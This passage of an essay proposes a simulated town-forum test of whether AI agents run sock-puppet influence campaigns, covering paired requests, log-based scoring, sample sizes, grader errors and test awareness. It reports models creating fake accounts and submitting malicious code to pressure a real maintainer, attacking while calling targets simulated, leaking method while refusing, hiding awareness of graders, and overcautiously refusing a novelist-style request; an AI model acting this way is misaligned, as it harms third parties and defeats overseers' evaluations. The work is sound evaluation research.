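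| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum, so the test may no longer measure further improvement. Its scores were in the range that Anthropic associates with a model that could run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because Claude simulated the campaign's targets, which might not react as people would.

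Anthropic kept a section on influence campaigns in the November card for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the biology part of that card, saying Anthropic should make clear what higher number would have crossed its threshold. Announcing such a number in advance would help with tests for influence campaigns too.

The ordinary versions of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, with full safety training, refused both campaigns. That is reassuring about voter suppression, but the task obviously violates Anthropic's policy. The refusals don't show how the same models would treat a volunteer who wants to save a clinic and mentions her extra logins halfway through the conversation.

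The relevant tests for request (h), in which a forum post tells AI assistants to email the board, are those on prompt injection, where someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read. The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark for this with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers. In the September version, which has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1), 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

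Those attacks are meant to make an agent leak private data, delete files or send money. A friendly appeal to upvote a thread about a clinic is much less alarming, and an agent that has learned to resist those attacks might still go along with it. A test of request (h) would need appeals that are polite, sincere and for a good cause.

### A simulated town forum

A test for the clinic secretary's requests could put an agent on a copy of the town forum. The test would also need a mailing list, email accounts and a web page where the health board accepts letters. The agent should be able to post, reply, vote, report people and open accounts, and these actions should have effects. For example, a vote should move a post up the page, and a letter should trigger a confirmation email.

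The simulated residents don't have to be persuasive, because the test measures the agent and not public opinion. Usman and Williamson's record-keeping is a good model. They kept a complete trace of every run and fixed the random seeds for their requests, which makes it easier for others to see how a result came about.

The copy must have no connection to the real internet, because a test of whether agents use sock puppets could easily lead them to create fake accounts on real sites. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people unconnected to the tests. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI had not authorised this, and it says no real harm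 resulted.

The core of the test would be pairs of requests that are identical except for one fact.

| What differs | First version | Second version | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Keep the clinic open | Close it and buy ambulances | Treats both alike |
| Number of accounts | Like three posts from her own account | Like them from that account and nine others she opened | Declines to use the other nine |
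| Disclosure | The template names the landlord who is paying | She wants the landlord left out | Offers a version that names the landlord |
| Consent | Fifty members have approved their letters | The members haven't seen them | Sends drafts to the members first |

A single pass rate would hide the most important result, which is whether the agent can tell the two versions in a pair apart. On the consent pair, an agent that sends every batch of fifty letters and an agent that refuses every batch would each get one version right and score 50%. Counting only the pairs in which the agent handled both versions correctly is better, because both of these agents would then score zero.

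The test also needs honest requests that sound suspicious. Anthropic's 300 legitimate election prompts are no longer very challenging, since its recent models refuse almost none of them. Harder prompts would include a request for a one-sided letter to "pressure the board", a teacher's request for examples of astroturfing, and a request for fifty letters for fifty members who will check them.

Honest requests deserve this attention because they are far more common. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% of conversations broke the company's election rules. At those rates, a million conversations would include about 5,100 on elections and 20 that broke the rules. A model that refused 1% of honest election requests would turn away about 50, more than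 twice the number that broke the rules. However, one rule-breaker can do far more damage than one refusal. A count of election conversations would also miss fake campaigns on other subjects, such as a clinic.

### Deception that emerges late

In some runs, the agent should begin a task that seems honest and learn otherwise only after it has started. In Anthropic's campaign test, the operator orders a change in the campaign's aim midway, which could be adapted for this. On the simulated forum, the secretary could first tell the agent that 50 members have approved their letters. After the agent has sent 20, she could write that the other 30 members haven't replied and that it should send their letters anyway.

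In other runs, nobody tells the agent anything, and the evidence is a detail in the results of its own work, such as confirmation emails that all arrive in one inbox. The tester can make this detail appear after the third letter in some runs and after the fortieth in others, to find out whether the agent becomes less careful once a task is nearly done.

Each of these tasks needs a second version in which the suspicious detail has an innocent explanation. In the first version, the shared inbox belongs to the secretary, who invented the members. In the second, it belongs to a library where a volunteer helps older residents send email, and the agent would learn this if it asked. Without the innocent version, an agent that abandons any long task at the first oddity would look like the safest one.

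### Scoring what the agent did

The tester should take the main score from the forum's database, which records how many posts, votes, reports and letters the agent produced and from which accounts. An agent can write a good refusal after it has submitted 12 letters, or claim to have posted something when the tool failed. Anthropic takes this approach in a browser test of prompt injection, where a program inside the test environment checks whether the attack worked.

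Testers should score the agent's words separately, because a refusal can still include the help the user asked for. In one election test, a user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with fabricated identities. It declined each time, but while declining it described how to put such a list together.

Wording also matters for disclosure. Some simulated residents should ask the agent whether they are talking to a person. RealityTest, a benchmark AISI published in June 2026, covers that question in five languages, in both text and speech, and is based on how real users probe an AI's identity. On the forum, the tester could compare the agent's answers when it posts under the group's name with its answers when the secretary has told it to sound like a neighbour.

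When evidence of deception appears partway through a task, a count works better than a pass or fail. If the shared inbox becomes visible after letter 12, an agent that stops at letter 13 has done much better than one that stops at letter 45. Testers could count the false letters sent after the evidence appeared, and separately record whether the agent told the secretary and offered to help withdraw the earlier ones.

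### Checking for political asymmetry

Anthropic has published a test of political even-handedness that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts taking opposing sides on 150 topics. A Claude model grades whether the two answers in each pair have similar depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% and refused 2.1% of the prompts, while Mythos 5 scored 94.9% and refused 5.1%.

An overall refusal rate can hide bias. A model that refuses 4% of requests from one side and none from the other has the same 2% average as a model that refuses 2% from each. The tester should therefore report the refusal rate for each side separately. The paired requests should also include causes that don't divide neatly into left and right, such as most local disputes.

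An agent can be biased in ways that a comparison of two essays wouldn't reveal. It might write equally good letters for both sides but ask one side three questions first, or pause one side's campaign at the first odd email and let the other's continue. The forum's log would show the number of questions, the delay and the number of letters sent for each side.

### How many trials the test needs

Suppose the agent refuses 40% of fifty-letter requests for keeping the clinic and 50% of the same requests for closing it. A tester who ran ten of each could easily miss that gap, or find one that isn't there. By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and want at least an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent trials needed in each condition is roughly

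*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 trials for each side. Detecting a smaller gap between the rates takes many more trials.

| Refusal rates to tell apart | Trials in each condition |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 95 |
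| 40% and 50% | 385 |
| 45% and 50% | 1,562 |

Not all the pairs need samples this large. A good agent should nearly always like a post from the secretary's own account and almost never from nine invented ones, and a few dozen trials would reveal a difference that big. The pair that varies the cause needs more trials, because the right result there is no difference. A tester who runs 385 trials per side and finds no significant gap still can't rule out a gap of five points.

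Independence between trials matters as much as their number. If a model rewords each of 20 scenarios 20 times, the resulting 400 trials are not independent. An agent that refuses a scenario because it mentions a sick child will probably refuse most of the rewordings for the same reason, so the later ones add little information.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of rewordings per scenario and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* is 0.3, the divisor for 20 rewordings is 6.7, so the 400 trials count as only about 60 independent trials. At the same *ρ*, a tester would need at least 116 different scenarios per condition to match 385 independent trials, however many times each scenario was reworded.

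The same caution applies to the system cards. Anthropic reports a 5-point margin of error for Mythos 5.1's 90% result in long election conversations, which is close to what 120 independent conversations would produce. But those 120 conversations come from 12 scenarios. Varying the users and the length should make conversations from the same scenario less alike, but if *ρ* were still 0.3, the margin would be about 10 points, and the differences in the first table would be weak evidence that the models behave differently.

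Matched requests can bring the required sample size back down. Suppose the tester runs both versions of every scenario, and the agent refuses both in 38% of scenarios and neither in 48%. In 2% it refuses only the request to keep the clinic, and in 12% only the request to close it. The refusal rates are still 40% and 50%, but about 108 scenarios would now be enough to detect the gap, because any other peculiarity of a scenario affects both versions. The reduction depends on how often the agent treats the two versions alike, so the tester should run a small trial first.

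### Graders and disputed answers

Reading thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so testers usually have another model grade them. Ahmed and colleagues found a case where this went wrong. One of OpenAI's rules told models to try to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR, the graders marked them down for breaking the rule, although CPR might have prevented the harm. A grader with a rule against "posting on behalf of others" might similarly fail an agent that sent 50 letters that their signers had approved.

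Small grading errors matter most when failures are rare. If an agent fails in 20 of 1,000 trials and the grader is right 95% of the time, the grader would catch 19 of the failures but also wrongly fail 49 of the 980 good runs. The reported failure rate would be 6.8% instead of 2%, and most of the reported failures would be the grader's mistakes. People should therefore check a random sample of the passes as well as the failures. Counting accounts and letters directly from the database also leaves the grader less to judge.

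Even a perfect grader would need someone to decide what the right answer is. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked Opus 5 to draft tweets in which fictional personas react to a debate. It declined because the drafts could serve as templates for astroturfing. Anthropic presents this as an improvement, but a novelist might make the same request, so Opus 5 could have first asked what the tweets were for.

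Anthropic's new influence test also counts partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful. That makes sense for an agent that writes half of a fake campaign and then has doubts. But applying this rule strictly to the shared inbox would fail an agent that sent 12 letters in good faith and stopped as soon as it saw the evidence.

Testers should write their marking rules before they see any results, and publish them. Several people with different politics should mark a sample without seeing one another's scores. They may well disagree over, for example, whether the assistant should write all fifty letters at once for a secretary who says her members will check them. Where markers disagree, reporting how often the assistant chose each response would be more honest than calling one response a failure.

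### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often notice that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

The model mentioned in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation, which it was, so the results can't be assumed to show how it behaves when it believes the users are real. But a model can mention this possibility and still act as it would have otherwise, so the figure doesn't mean that its behaviour changed in 96% of cases.

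An agent that thinks it is being tested might refuse to use the fifty logins on the simulated forum but use them on a real one, or do the reverse, so its suspicion could skew the results in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran AISI's July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets weren't real people, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

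Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model believed it was in a simulation. An agent that floods a forum because "these residents are probably simulated" might use the same excuse with real ones. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model suspects it is in a simulation.

Discarding every run in which the agent mentions a test wouldn't solve the problem. If 96% of runs mention one, only 4% would remain, and those would probably come from unusual scenarios. Models can also suspect a test without writing it down. When Anthropic examined Opus 5's internal workings, it found cases where the model was aware of a grader but didn't mention it.

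A tester could measure how much the agent's suspicion that the forum is fake matters by running each scenario in a bare version and in a richer one, with old forum threads, spelling mistakes and residents who talk about other things. In a third version, the tester would tell the agent that the forum is a simulation. If the agent uses the fifty logins equally rarely in all three, suspicion probably isn't driving the result. If it uses them far more often on the bare forum, its restraint depends on believing the residents are real.

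A developer could also check the results from the simulated forum against records of conversations with real people. It could search those records, with names removed, for requests like the secretary's and compare how often the assistant asked about consent in each setting. Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 conversations suggests that the data exist. But if such requests are as rare as violations of Anthropic's election rules, a sample of that size would contain about five.
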